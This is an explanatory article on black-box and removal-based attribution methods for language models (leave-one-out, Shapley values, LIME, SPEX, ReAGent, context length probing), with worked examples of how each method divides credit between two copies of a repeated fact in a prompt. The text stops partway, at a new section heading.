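# Black-box explanation methods for Transformer language models compared with gradient and attention-based attribution

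## Explaining a language model's output by scoring its input

Given some text, a language model returns a probability for every possible next piece. A system can write answers, summaries or computer code by repeatedly picking a piece, appending it and running the model again. One way to explain an output is an attribution, a set of scores meant to measure how much each part of the input mattered to that output. Each part that gets a score is called a unit, and it can be a word, a sentence or a whole document. If a model summarises a lease and gets the notice period wrong, an attribution over the sentences of the lease should identify the ones that led to the mistake, or show that none did.

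Researchers compute these scores in different ways. Black-box methods alter the input, run the model again and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods use calculus to calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Attention methods use weights that the model computes as it combines information from different parts of the text. The results often conflict. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists disagreement between popular methods among the field's known limitations. Some of this disagreement comes from flaws in the methods, and some occurs because they measure different things. Distinguishing these causes requires a rough understanding of what the model computes.

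### From tokens to probabilities

Most language models in use are Transformers, a neural-network design from 2017, and most of those are causal language models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. One example of a prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and", from *AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023).

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector in two steps. In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel. To update the vector of token i, a head computes one attention weight for each token j up to and including i:

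a(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the head computes from tokens i and j, and d is their length. Softmax exponentiates each number in a list and divides each result by their total, which gives positive shares that sum to 1. The head then transforms each token's vector with the head's own matrix, multiplies the result by that token's share, and adds the sum of these products to the vector of token i. Information from "burgers" can therefore reach the vector for "and", but not the reverse, because "and" comes later.

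In the other step, a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately, so one token can affect another token's vector only through attention (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). But attention mixes the vectors in every layer. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "burgers" already includes information from "Ben" and "likes", so a large attention weight on that position does not necessarily mean that the word "burgers" mattered.

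After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix. This gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In Deiseroth and colleagues' example, "fries" gets a probability of about 0.18.

The model computes the probability of "fries" from the input embeddings using functions that are smooth almost everywhere, so we can calculate how fast that probability would change if a number in the embedding of "burgers" changed slightly. The gradient is the set of these rates for every number in every input embedding. A single token often has thousands of them, so a gradient method needs a rule for reducing them to one score per token. Attention weights also need a rule, because each head in each layer has its own set.

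### Choosing the number to explain

An attribution needs a quantity that can go up or down. For a single next token, the probability is an obvious choice, but choosing a quantity for a whole answer is harder. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes generation as a series of classifications over the vocabulary, each with an input one token longer than the last, so a forty-token answer requires forty predictions. Measuring how much a sentence in the prompt changed the answer requires first choosing one number to represent the whole answer.

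The usual number is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the answer's tokens, this probability is the product of the n token probabilities. Products like this get tiny: two hundred tokens at 0.8 each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Logarithms turn the product into a manageable sum:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

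*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as its target. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides it by n and uses the mean. The choice hardly matters for one fixed answer, because dividing by n shrinks every score by the same factor. It does affect comparisons between answers, because the sum falls as an answer gets longer.

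Suppose a model assigns probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three tokens of its answer. Their product is 0.36, and its natural logarithm is −1.02. To score a sentence in the prompt, we delete it and give the model the shortened prompt followed by the original answer, rather than generating a new one. We then read the new probability of each answer token. If the middle token's probability drops to 0.1 and the others stay the same, the log-probability is −2.63. The deletion lowered it by 1.61, entirely because of the middle token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores prompt tokens by a difference of this kind, the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with the token and without it.

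The scores can change considerably depending on which output number is explained. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) explained the same generated tokens using the logit, the log-probability and the probability as targets. Each explanation used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Across 120 short factual questions, the rankings of prompt tokens for log-probability and probability had a rank correlation of only 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlations for the other two pairs of targets were 0.57 and 0.62.

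Explaining a probability can rank prompt tokens differently from explaining its logarithm, even though the two always rise and fall together. The gradient of a probability p is p times the gradient of log p. At a single input, the factor p is the same for every prompt token, so it cannot reorder them. Along a path of inputs, p changes, so the two targets weight parts of the path differently. Nguyen's figures come from one method and mainly one model, and other methods may be less sensitive to the choice of target.

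An explanation method must also specify which tokens to score, because once a model has begun its answer, its own earlier words are part of its input. Nguyen's example is a translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", so a method that scores everything before "noir" correctly gives them weight. Someone who wants to know which English word accounts for "noir" needs to score only the prompt, while keeping the French words in the input. On the 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to the formatting tokens that wrap a chat prompt. When Nguyen held the earlier answer tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding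 that the prompt did not matter because most of the weight is on the model's own words.

### What each level of access allows

Whether anyone can compute these numbers depends on what the model's owner lets out, and commercial services differ in how much they return.

| Access | What the user gets | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only | generated text | change the prompt and compare the new text with the old |
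| Probability | text, plus probabilities for output tokens | change the prompt and measure the change in the old answer's probability |
| White-box | weights and all internal computation | all of the above, and also use gradients or attention weights, or intervene inside the model |

Text-only and probability access are both black-box access because the user sees only the model's inputs and outputs. However, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" only for text-only access and calls methods that need logits "gray-box".

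When a model returns only text, the explanation method can't track log-probability and needs another measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have the model answer the altered prompt afresh and compute how similar the new answer is to the original. This similarity can stay the same while the probability of the original answer falls substantially, as long as the model still writes much the same thing.

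Most black-box methods use ablation, which means removing or replacing units of the input to see how the output changes. A method can also ablate inside the model, and it then needs white-box access even if it never computes a gradient. In AtMan, for example, Deiseroth and colleagues leave the prompt unchanged and multiply one token's attention scores by 0.1 before the softmax, in every head of every layer. They then record how much worse the model predicts the target. When the target is "fries", suppressing "burgers" has the largest effect. AtMan needs only forward runs of the model, one per token, but it can't be run through an interface that only accepts and returns text.

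Methods in this family differ in how thoroughly they remove a unit. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) masks a token in every head and layer, so at full strength no other token can draw on it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the attention weights on one reasoning step to zero when the model computes a later token, but does not recompute the steps in between. Those steps may already contain some of the removed step's content, so the paper treats the result as an approximation.

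Deleting a sentence from a prompt shifts the position of everything after it, while masking the sentence leaves positions unchanged. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) ran the same ablations both ways on two Qwen3 models, removing either the model's reasoning or some of the supplied passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the share of exactly correct answers differed by at most three percentage points between deletion and masking. This suggests that the choice has little effect on average, but it could still change the scores for a single prompt.

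### Faithful and plausible attributions

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. For an attribution, faithfulness means how well the scores match what drove the output. They think strict faithfulness is probably out of reach and argue for treating it as a matter of degree.

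*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how an attribution can be plausible but unfaithful. A user asks for the capital of Germany and supplies two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin". An attribution that puts nearly all its weight on the first document will look plausible to readers. But the model very likely learned this fact in training and may have answered without using the document, in which case the attribution is unfaithful. The answer is the same either way, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model used the document.

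Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of the citations the model wrote into its own answers were unfaithful. These citations are not attribution scores, so the figure does not apply to the methods discussed here, but it suggests that cases like the Berlin one are not rare.

If deleting the document makes "Berlin" disappear from the output, the document mattered. If "Berlin" stays, the result is ambiguous, because the model may never have used the document, or may have used it and then fallen back on what it learned in training once the document was gone. Researchers have devised many tests of faithfulness, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem, because each test rests on its own assumptions and their results vary. A case simple enough to work through by hand shows much of the difficulty.

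### A fact stated twice

A prompt contains sentence A, "The bridge opened in 1932." Some unrelated text follows, then sentence B, which repeats A word for word, and then a question about the year the bridge opened. Treat "1932" as a single token, and suppose the model gives it these probabilities:

| Sentences left in the prompt | Probability of "1932" |
| --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 |
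| B only | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.1 |

Together, sentences A and B raise the probability by 0.8, or the log-probability by ln 9 (about 2.2). An attribution method has to divide this increase between A and B.

Equal shares seem fair because the table treats A and B alike. Each sentence might also earn full credit, since either would have been enough alone, or no credit, since the model didn't need either one when it had the other. People who design payments for publishers face a similar problem when several outlets report the same fact. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) considers splitting the money equally, giving it to whoever reported the fact first, or paying each outlet for what it adds beyond the others. *MaxShapley* (2025) gives no extra value to a second source for the same point by default, but allows that an independent source, unlike a copy, may deserve something for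 corroboration. A payment scheme can adopt one of these rules, but a faithful attribution also has to match what the model did, which the four probabilities don't determine.

Real documents repeat facts often enough for this to matter. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents such as financial filings and survey reports. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions depended on a fact that also appeared somewhere other than the place the benchmark's makers had marked. A language model labelled the questions for this repetition, and a check by two human reviewers suggested that the true share is nearer a third. In one survey report, the number that answers the question appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

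Yuan and colleagues then gave four models pages that included such a copy. When they covered the marked location, 76% to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with only 20% to 53% when they covered every known copy. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, but the gap is wide in all four.

When the input contains two copies of the same information, A and B, covering A, B or both cannot reveal which copy the model used. A comes before B, so in a causal model the vectors for A's tokens cannot contain information from B, but the vectors for B's tokens may already contain information from A when the question's tokens attend to them.

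## Removing parts of the input and measuring the change in probability

A user who can see the model's probabilities can reproduce the bridge table by deleting A, B or both and reading the new probability of "1932" each time. The user must then turn the four probabilities into two scores, one for A and one for B. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 explanation methods can each be described by three choices: how to remove a unit, which output to measure, and how to summarise the changes as a score.

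Let N be the set of all n units, and let v(S) be the output number when the prompt keeps only the units in S. For the bridge prompt, the units are sentences A and B, and the question and the unrelated text always stay in the prompt. v(N) is 0.9, and v(∅), with neither sentence, is 0.1.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest removal method deletes one unit at a time and records the drop:

score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

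The user supplies a prompt, a way of dividing it into units and the original answer, and gets back one signed score per unit. For n units, this takes n + 1 model calls, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to words, phrases, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units in the network. It uses negative scores for error analysis, because they point to words that made the model do worse.

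For the bridge prompt, leave-one-out gives both A and B a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. These scores are correct in that deleting either sentence alone does not change the probability. But a user who concludes that neither sentence matters and deletes both will see the probability fall by 0.8. Deleting units in pairs would reveal this, but it would take 4,950 more calls for 100 units and would still miss a fact that appears three times.

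### Shapley values

Leave-one-out measures a unit's contribution only when every other unit is present. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on games with many players, averages the contribution over all the situations in which the unit could arrive. Start with an empty prompt, add the units one by one in some order, and note how much v changes when unit i goes in. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all n! orders:

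φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. The two sentences in the bridge prompt, A and B, can be added in only two orders. If A is added first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8, and B then adds nothing. If B is added first, the gains are swapped. Each sentence's average gain is 0.4.

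Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a reason to prefer this average. They considered every method whose explanation is a constant plus one number for each unit present, and asked for three properties:

- The constant and the scores add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy).
- A unit that is missing from the input gets zero (missingness).
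- If the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall (consistency).

Only Shapley values have all three properties. Leave-one-out fails local accuracy on the bridge prompt, where its scores sum to 0 even though the sentences together raise v by 0.8. But the theorem is only about how to divide v, and v alone isn't enough to determine which copy the model used.

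Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for more than a handful of units, because the formula requires v for all 2ⁿ subsets. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computed them for five components of the instructions given to an AI agent, which took 32 subsets. Twenty units require about a million subsets, and 100 units require about 10³⁰.

One way around this is to draw a random order, add the units one at a time, record each change, and repeat with new orders. Each order requires n − 1 new calls, because the empty and full prompts are the same for every order. In the bridge example, a random order gives A either 0.8 or 0 with equal probability, so the average over m orders has a standard error of 0.4/√m. That is 0.04 for 100 orders and 0.02 for 400. With 100 units, 100 orders require about 9,900 calls.

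Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets at the same numbers by regression (SHAP is their name for Shapley values used this way). It evaluates v on many subsets and fits a linear surrogate model,

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the units i in S,

by least squares, giving a subset with k of the n units the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full prompt, which forces g to match the model there. It is also larger for nearly empty and nearly full prompts than for half-full ones. With 100 units, the subsets of size 1 together get about 25 times the weight of all the subsets of size 50. If the regression covers every subset, the fitted φᵢ are exactly the Shapley values. In practice the user picks a number of subsets that they can afford, and Lundberg and Lee found that fitting all the scores jointly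 needs fewer calls than sampling each one for the same accuracy.

The number of samples KernelSHAP needs depends on the model and the text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) ran it with 200 samples per input on BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, and found the explanations sensitive to which samples it drew. The paper instead trains a second model to predict the Shapley values directly, with no further calls to the model under study. About 5,000 training examples gave high accuracy, but explaining a different model requires a new training set.

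### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had already proposed a linear surrogate, under the name LIME. It is less principled than KernelSHAP about its weights, but it produces a short list that a person can read. For a text, the steps are:

1. Draw a random mask: pick how many words to keep, then pick which ones, both uniformly at random.
2. Run the model on the words that remain and record v.
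3. Give the sample a proximity weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text (cosine distance, in the paper) and σ is a width that the user sets.
4. After N samples, use a lasso regression, which pushes most coefficients to zero, to choose K words.
5. Fit the weights of those K words by weighted least squares.

The method outputs K words with positive or negative weights and requires N calls to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues report that with N = 5,000, explaining a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. At one second per call, a language model would take over 80 minutes to run that many calls one after another.

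The paper's strongest example for the method is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Unlike the accuracy figure, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

To see what a linear fit does with two copies, first ignore the proximity weights and fit all four bridge subsets equally. The best fit is 0.3, plus 0.4 if A is present, plus 0.4 if B is present. These are the same two scores as the Shapley values, but the surrogate behind them is different:

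| Sentences left | Model | Equal-weight linear fit | KernelSHAP's fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The equal-weight fit explains two thirds of the variance in the four values, but it predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the full prompt. KernelSHAP's fit explains only one third, because it is exact when both copies of the year or neither are removed but badly wrong when one is removed. The two fits agree on 0.4 only because there are two units. If the prompt stated the year three times, and any one copy were enough, the Shapley value of each copy would be 0.27 and the equal-weight fit would give 0.2.

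Proximity weights change the scores again. Suppose the full prompt gets weight 1, each single-sentence prompt 0.5 and the empty one 0.1. The fit then gives each sentence 0.16. The scores shrink towards zero as the weight on the empty prompt does, because the model gives 0.9 on every other prompt. On this prompt, LIME with a narrow kernel therefore approaches the leave-one-out answer, while a wide kernel brings each score close to 0.4. The data don't determine the right width. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME more generally for setting its weights heuristically, which means its scores need not add up to the output or satisfy consistency. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users tend to overlook.

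Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits. This seems like good advice for any of these methods, because a reader who sees "0.4 and 0.4, two thirds of the variance explained" at least knows that the explanation is incomplete. ContextCite, a later method for tracing answers to source passages, also fits a sparse linear surrogate to random ablations.

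### What replaces the missing text

The bridge table assumes that removing a sentence means deleting it, but a sentence can also be masked or replaced, and each method changes what the score measures. Suppose a prompt states the year only once. Deleting that sentence shows what the model predicts without the fact. Putting a mask token there shows what it predicts when the input signals that text is missing. Replacing the sentence with "The bridge opened in 1957" introduces a competing answer, so the probability of "1932" will probably fall further than under deletion. If deletion lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and the false year lowers it from 0.9 to 0.01, the log-probability drops by 2.2 and 4.5 respectively.

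Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three definitions of absence for Shapley-type methods. The first replaces the missing units with a fixed reference. The second replaces them with values drawn from a reference distribution, regardless of the remaining units, and averages the results. The third, the conditional definition, averages over values that could plausibly occur given the remaining units. The second and third definitions give the same Shapley values only if the units are statistically independent, which the words of a text never are. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally and then approximate them by assuming independence, so in practice "SHAP" can refer to either definition.

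Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that replacing a word with a predefined value such as zero yields an out-of-distribution input, so the explanation may reflect the model's reaction to a broken sentence. They instead marginalise the word out by averaging the prediction over the words that could have stood there, weighted by how likely each one is. Mask tokens partly solve the problem, since BERT saw them throughout its training, but causal language models generally did not, so a mask token is also out of distribution for them.

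Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, fill the gaps with text from a second model, RoBERTa, which is a relative of BERT trained to guess missing words. To explain one output token, ReAGent starts from random scores for the tokens before it and repeats a short loop:

1. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's guesses.
2. Measure the drop Δp in the probability of the original output token.
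3. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens by logit((1 + Δp)/2), and lower the others by the same amount.
4. Rescale all the scores with a softmax, so that they are positive and sum to 1.

If Δp is 0.4, for example, step 3 moves the scores by about 0.85 in each direction before the rescaling. By default, the loop stops when the original output token is still among the model's top three after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Zhao and Shan average three runs because the choice of tokens is random.

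On GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a ReAGent run using RoBERTa's replacements took 108 to 364 rounds on average, compared with 3,100 to 4,900 using random words and 1,600 to 2,800 using random words of the same part of speech. Each round needs one call for the altered prompt and another for the stopping test, so explaining a single output token with three runs takes roughly 650 to 2,200 calls, even for prompts of only 35 to 50 tokens. ReAGent did better than seven gradient, attention and LIME baselines in 17 of 18 averaged comparisons on Zhao and Shan's faithfulness measures. It isn't clear that RoBERTa's fluent replacements explain this result, because random words scored higher than RoBERTa's guesses for all six models on the measure of how far the prediction moves when important tokens are removed.

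Another limitation comes from the softmax in step 4, which makes every score positive and the scores sum to 1. The scores therefore can't show that a token made the model's answer less likely, or that the prompt as a whole had little effect on it.

Fluent replacements can also restore the information they were meant to remove. In the bridge prompt, a model that fills in "The bridge opened in …" from the surrounding text may well write "1932" again, because the other copy is still there. The same can happen with a fact that appears only once, if the rest of the text implies it. A unit therefore gets credit only for what the remaining text doesn't already imply, which may be what the user wants but is different from the effect of deleting the unit.

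### Interactions between units

All the scores so far go to single units, and no pair of single scores can describe the bridge prompt, because the effect of A depends on whether B is there. An interaction term measures that dependence directly:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8

Each sentence alone adds 0.8 to the probability, and both together also add 0.8, so the interaction term must be −0.8. With this term, the surrogate 0.1 + 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.8ab reproduces all four probabilities exactly, where a and b are 1 if the corresponding sentence is present and 0 if not. The Shapley value splits the −0.8 equally between the two sentences, which lowers each sentence's score from 0.8 to 0.4, so the scores no longer show that the sentences are redundant.

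Interactions can also be positive. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give positive credit to "never" and "fails" separately, even though both usually signal complaint. The praise comes from the pair, and masking "never" alone turns the model's classification negative. *More Is Not Always Better* counted 183 cases of this general type among its prompt components, in which a component contributed more when more of the others were already present.

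Searching for interactions by brute force gets expensive quickly. With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of up to five. According to Kang and colleagues, existing benchmarks for interaction methods stopped at around 20 units. Their method, SPEX, and its successor ProxySPEX rewrite v as a Fourier sum, which has one coefficient F(T) for every group of units T:

v(S) = Σ over all T of (−1)^|T ∩ S| × F(T)

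A coefficient F(T) is added if the prompt keeps an even number of the units in T and subtracted if it keeps an odd number. For the bridge prompt, F(∅) is 0.7 and the coefficients of {A}, {B} and {A, B} are each −0.2. Keeping only A gives 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9, the correct value. The variance of v over all subsets is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding F(∅). An equal-weight linear fit keeps the coefficients of A and B and drops the pair's coefficient. Since all three are the same size, the fit explains two thirds of the variance, the figure given earlier. Shapley values and interaction terms also follow from the coefficients by simple formulas, so one good estimate of F yields several kinds of attribution.

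There are still 2ⁿ coefficients, and SPEX depends on most of them being close to zero (sparsity) and on the large ones belonging to small groups, mostly of fewer than five units. It chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into a limited number of bins, and it can measure only the sum of each bin. If large coefficients are rare, many bins will contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the masks in a pattern taken from error-correcting codes. Each shift either flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which units are in its group, so SPEX can decode the group from the sequence of signs. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found and tries the remaining bins again.

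SPEX takes about 20,000 model calls for 100 units. If the other settings stay fixed, the number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so 1,000 units take about 30,000 calls. SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, so the calls can run in parallel.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of calls by using another regularity, which is that large interactions tend to be hierarchical. If a group of three units has a large coefficient, the pairs inside it usually do too. To test this, they ran SPEX on 20 inputs each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task and took the groups with the largest coefficients. When they removed one unit at a time from each group, on average more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest coefficients.

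Boosted decision trees suit this structure. A boosted model is a sum of small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left, and a tree reaches an interaction by splitting on one unit and then on another further down. A single tree captures the bridge prompt exactly: if A is present, predict 0.9; if not, check B, and predict 0.9 or 0.1. ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Draw random masks, each keeping or hiding every unit with equal chance.
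2. Query the language model on each masked prompt and record v.
3. Fit boosted trees that predict v from the mask, using cross-validation to choose their settings.
4. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.

An optional regression on the same data then refines the coefficients that remain.

Both papers judge a surrogate by R², the share of variance that it explains on fresh random masks. Kang and colleagues tested film reviews on DistilBERT, a small classifier derived from BERT, and two question-answering sets on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The question sets were HotpotQA, with sentences as units, and DROP, with words as units, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. SPEX improved on methods that score single units by up to 20%. Butler and colleagues added image captions scored by CLIP,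 a model that matches pictures with text. They used inputs of 60 to 512 units and found ProxySPEX about 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso fit on average. (Their main text names Llama models of 8 billion parameters for the question sets, and their appendix names the 3-billion one.)

ProxySPEX matched SPEX with roughly a tenth of the model calls. Butler and colleagues show this saving for the film reviews and the image captions, using a classifier and an image–text matcher, neither of which generates text. Some saving is likely with a causal language model too, but its size is less certain.

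Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their baselines because it had scored an R² below zero on the same data, worse than always guessing the average. But a poor R² on random masks doesn't by itself mean that the Shapley scores are wrong. In the bridge table, the two linear surrogates assign the same scores to A and B, yet KernelSHAP's explains half as much variance because it has to match the model on the full and empty prompts.

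In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) identify a different weakness in ProxySPEX, which reports the interactions of its trees rather than those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but extracts the interactions with a faster exact formula, so the trees can be deeper. It can then estimate the interactions in the trees' prediction errors and add them to the result. Across 54 datasets, including some for language, ProxySHAP had lower error than both ProxySPEX and a KernelSHAP-type regression method, often by orders of magnitude. The team measured error as distance from the true Shapley interactions, which they could compute by brute force only for up to 25 units.

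The correction isn't always worth making. For interactions among up to k units, its noise grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of calls. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units, which leaves out most long prompts.

It is less clear whether people can use the results. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues think this suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. SPEX's result is a better clue than SHAP's,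 but a person still has to explain how the four words are connected.

### Strengths and limits

Removal methods work on any model that accepts an input and returns a number. The cases above include decision trees, BERT-style classifiers, an image–text model and a closed commercial model, and none of the methods required knowledge of how the model was built. Because the user edits the prompt and measures the model's response, these methods also show that the edit causes the change in v. Sarpong and Commey rightly object to reading attributions in general as causal, and their objection applies here whenever the replacement text depends on the rest of the prompt, as it does under the conditional definition. Even with plain deletion, the causal claim covers only the edits the user made. Using a linear fit or a set of trees to extend it to other edits relies on the assumption that the fitted model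 holds for them.

The price is model calls. For 100 units:

| Method | What comes out | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | one score per unit | 101 |
| Shapley, exact | one score per unit | about 10³⁰ |
| Shapley, 100 sampled orders | one score per unit | about 9,900 |
| KernelSHAP | one score per unit | the user's choice |
| LIME | weights for K chosen units | the user's choice (5,000 in the original timings) |
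| SPEX | scores for units and groups | about 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | scores for units and groups | about 1,300 to 5,300 at the settings tested |

A longer answer doesn't require more calls, because one run scores all of its tokens. ReAGent is an exception, since its stopping rule depends on the token it explains. A longer prompt makes every call take more compute. With a 10,000-token prompt, 5,000 calls process 50 million input tokens to explain one answer. AttriBoT is a set of approximations to leave-one-out, developed largely because even n + 1 calls can be too many.

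Many of those calls also use text that nobody would write. If each of 100 sentences stays or goes at random, about 95% of the masked prompts keep between 40 and 60 of them. The R² figures for SPEX and ProxySPEX therefore describe how the model behaves when about half the document is missing, and a surrogate could predict that behavior well and still miss what matters when the prompt is nearly complete. Leave-one-out stays near the original text and avoids most of this problem, but it can miss the importance of a fact that appears twice, because removing one copy leaves the other in place. The same unnatural inputs distort many tests of faithfulness.

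Finally, the scores depend on how the user divides the text. If A and B belong to one document, leave-one-out gives that document 0.8 when the units are documents, but gives A and B 0 each when the units are sentences. Shapley values also change if sentence A is split into "The bridge opened" and "in 1932" while B stays whole. If neither half of A is useful without the other, each half gets 0.13 and B's share rises from 0.4 to 0.53. A's total falls from 0.4 to 0.27, although the prompt and the model's behaviour are unchanged.

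## Measuring how a prediction changes as the context grows

*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2023) measures how each context token changes a prediction as the context grows. The model predicts the same token from the last token before it, then from the last two, the last three and so on. Each context token gets a score for how much closer it brings the prediction to the one the model makes with the full context. Deleting random sentences leaves gaps in a prompt, but this method cuts text only from the front, so the remaining text is an unbroken passage that ends where the original did.

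In one of their example stories, a barn owl swoops through a dining-room window and a man later explains that his wife is mortally afraid of "birds". As the context for "birds" grows backwards through the story, most added tokens hardly change the prediction, but "owl" and "swoop" change it noticeably.

### From divergences to scores

Let xₙ₊₁ be the target token, and let P_c be the model's probabilities for the next token when it sees only the last c tokens before the target. The longest context has L tokens. For each shorter context, the method computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the full-context prediction:

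D(c) = Σ over tokens w in the vocabulary of P_L(w) × ln [ P_L(w) / P_c(w) ]

D(c) is zero if the shorter context gives exactly the same probabilities and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The context token x_m first appears when the context reaches n − m + 1 tokens, and its differential importance score is the drop in divergence at that point:

score of x_m = D(n − m) − D(n − m + 1)

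(The published formula has both lengths one lower, which doesn't fit the paper's own definition of context length.)

In the bridge prompt, sentence B is nearer to the question than A. Assume that the unrelated text between them has no effect, use sentences as units, and treat all answers other than "1932" as one outcome. The divergence for the question alone is then

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

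| Context | Probability of "1932" | Divergence | Score of the sentence just added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| question | 0.1 | 1.76 | |
| B, question | 0.9 | 0 | B: 1.76 |
| A, B, question | 0.9 | 0 | A: 0 |

Treating the wrong answers as one outcome hides any shift in probability among them. If the most likely wrong year were 1957 given the question alone and 1923 given the full prompt, the true divergence would be somewhat higher. The increase would be small because the formula multiplies it by 0.1, the total probability of wrong answers under the full prompt.

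The scores always add up to the divergence at the shortest context. Each D(c) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

[D(1) − D(2)] + [D(2) − D(3)] + … + [D(L − 1) − D(L)] = D(1) − D(L) = D(1)

D(L) is zero because it compares the full-context prediction with itself. The token just before the target gets no score, since even the shortest context contains it. In the bridge example, the shortest context is the question, and the scores add up to 1.76.

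These scores measure each unit's contribution when units are added in one fixed order, nearest first, whereas Shapley values average contributions over all orders. If A were added before B, A would get the 1.76 and B would get 0, so the Shapley value of each sentence on this scale is 0.88.

### The sliding window

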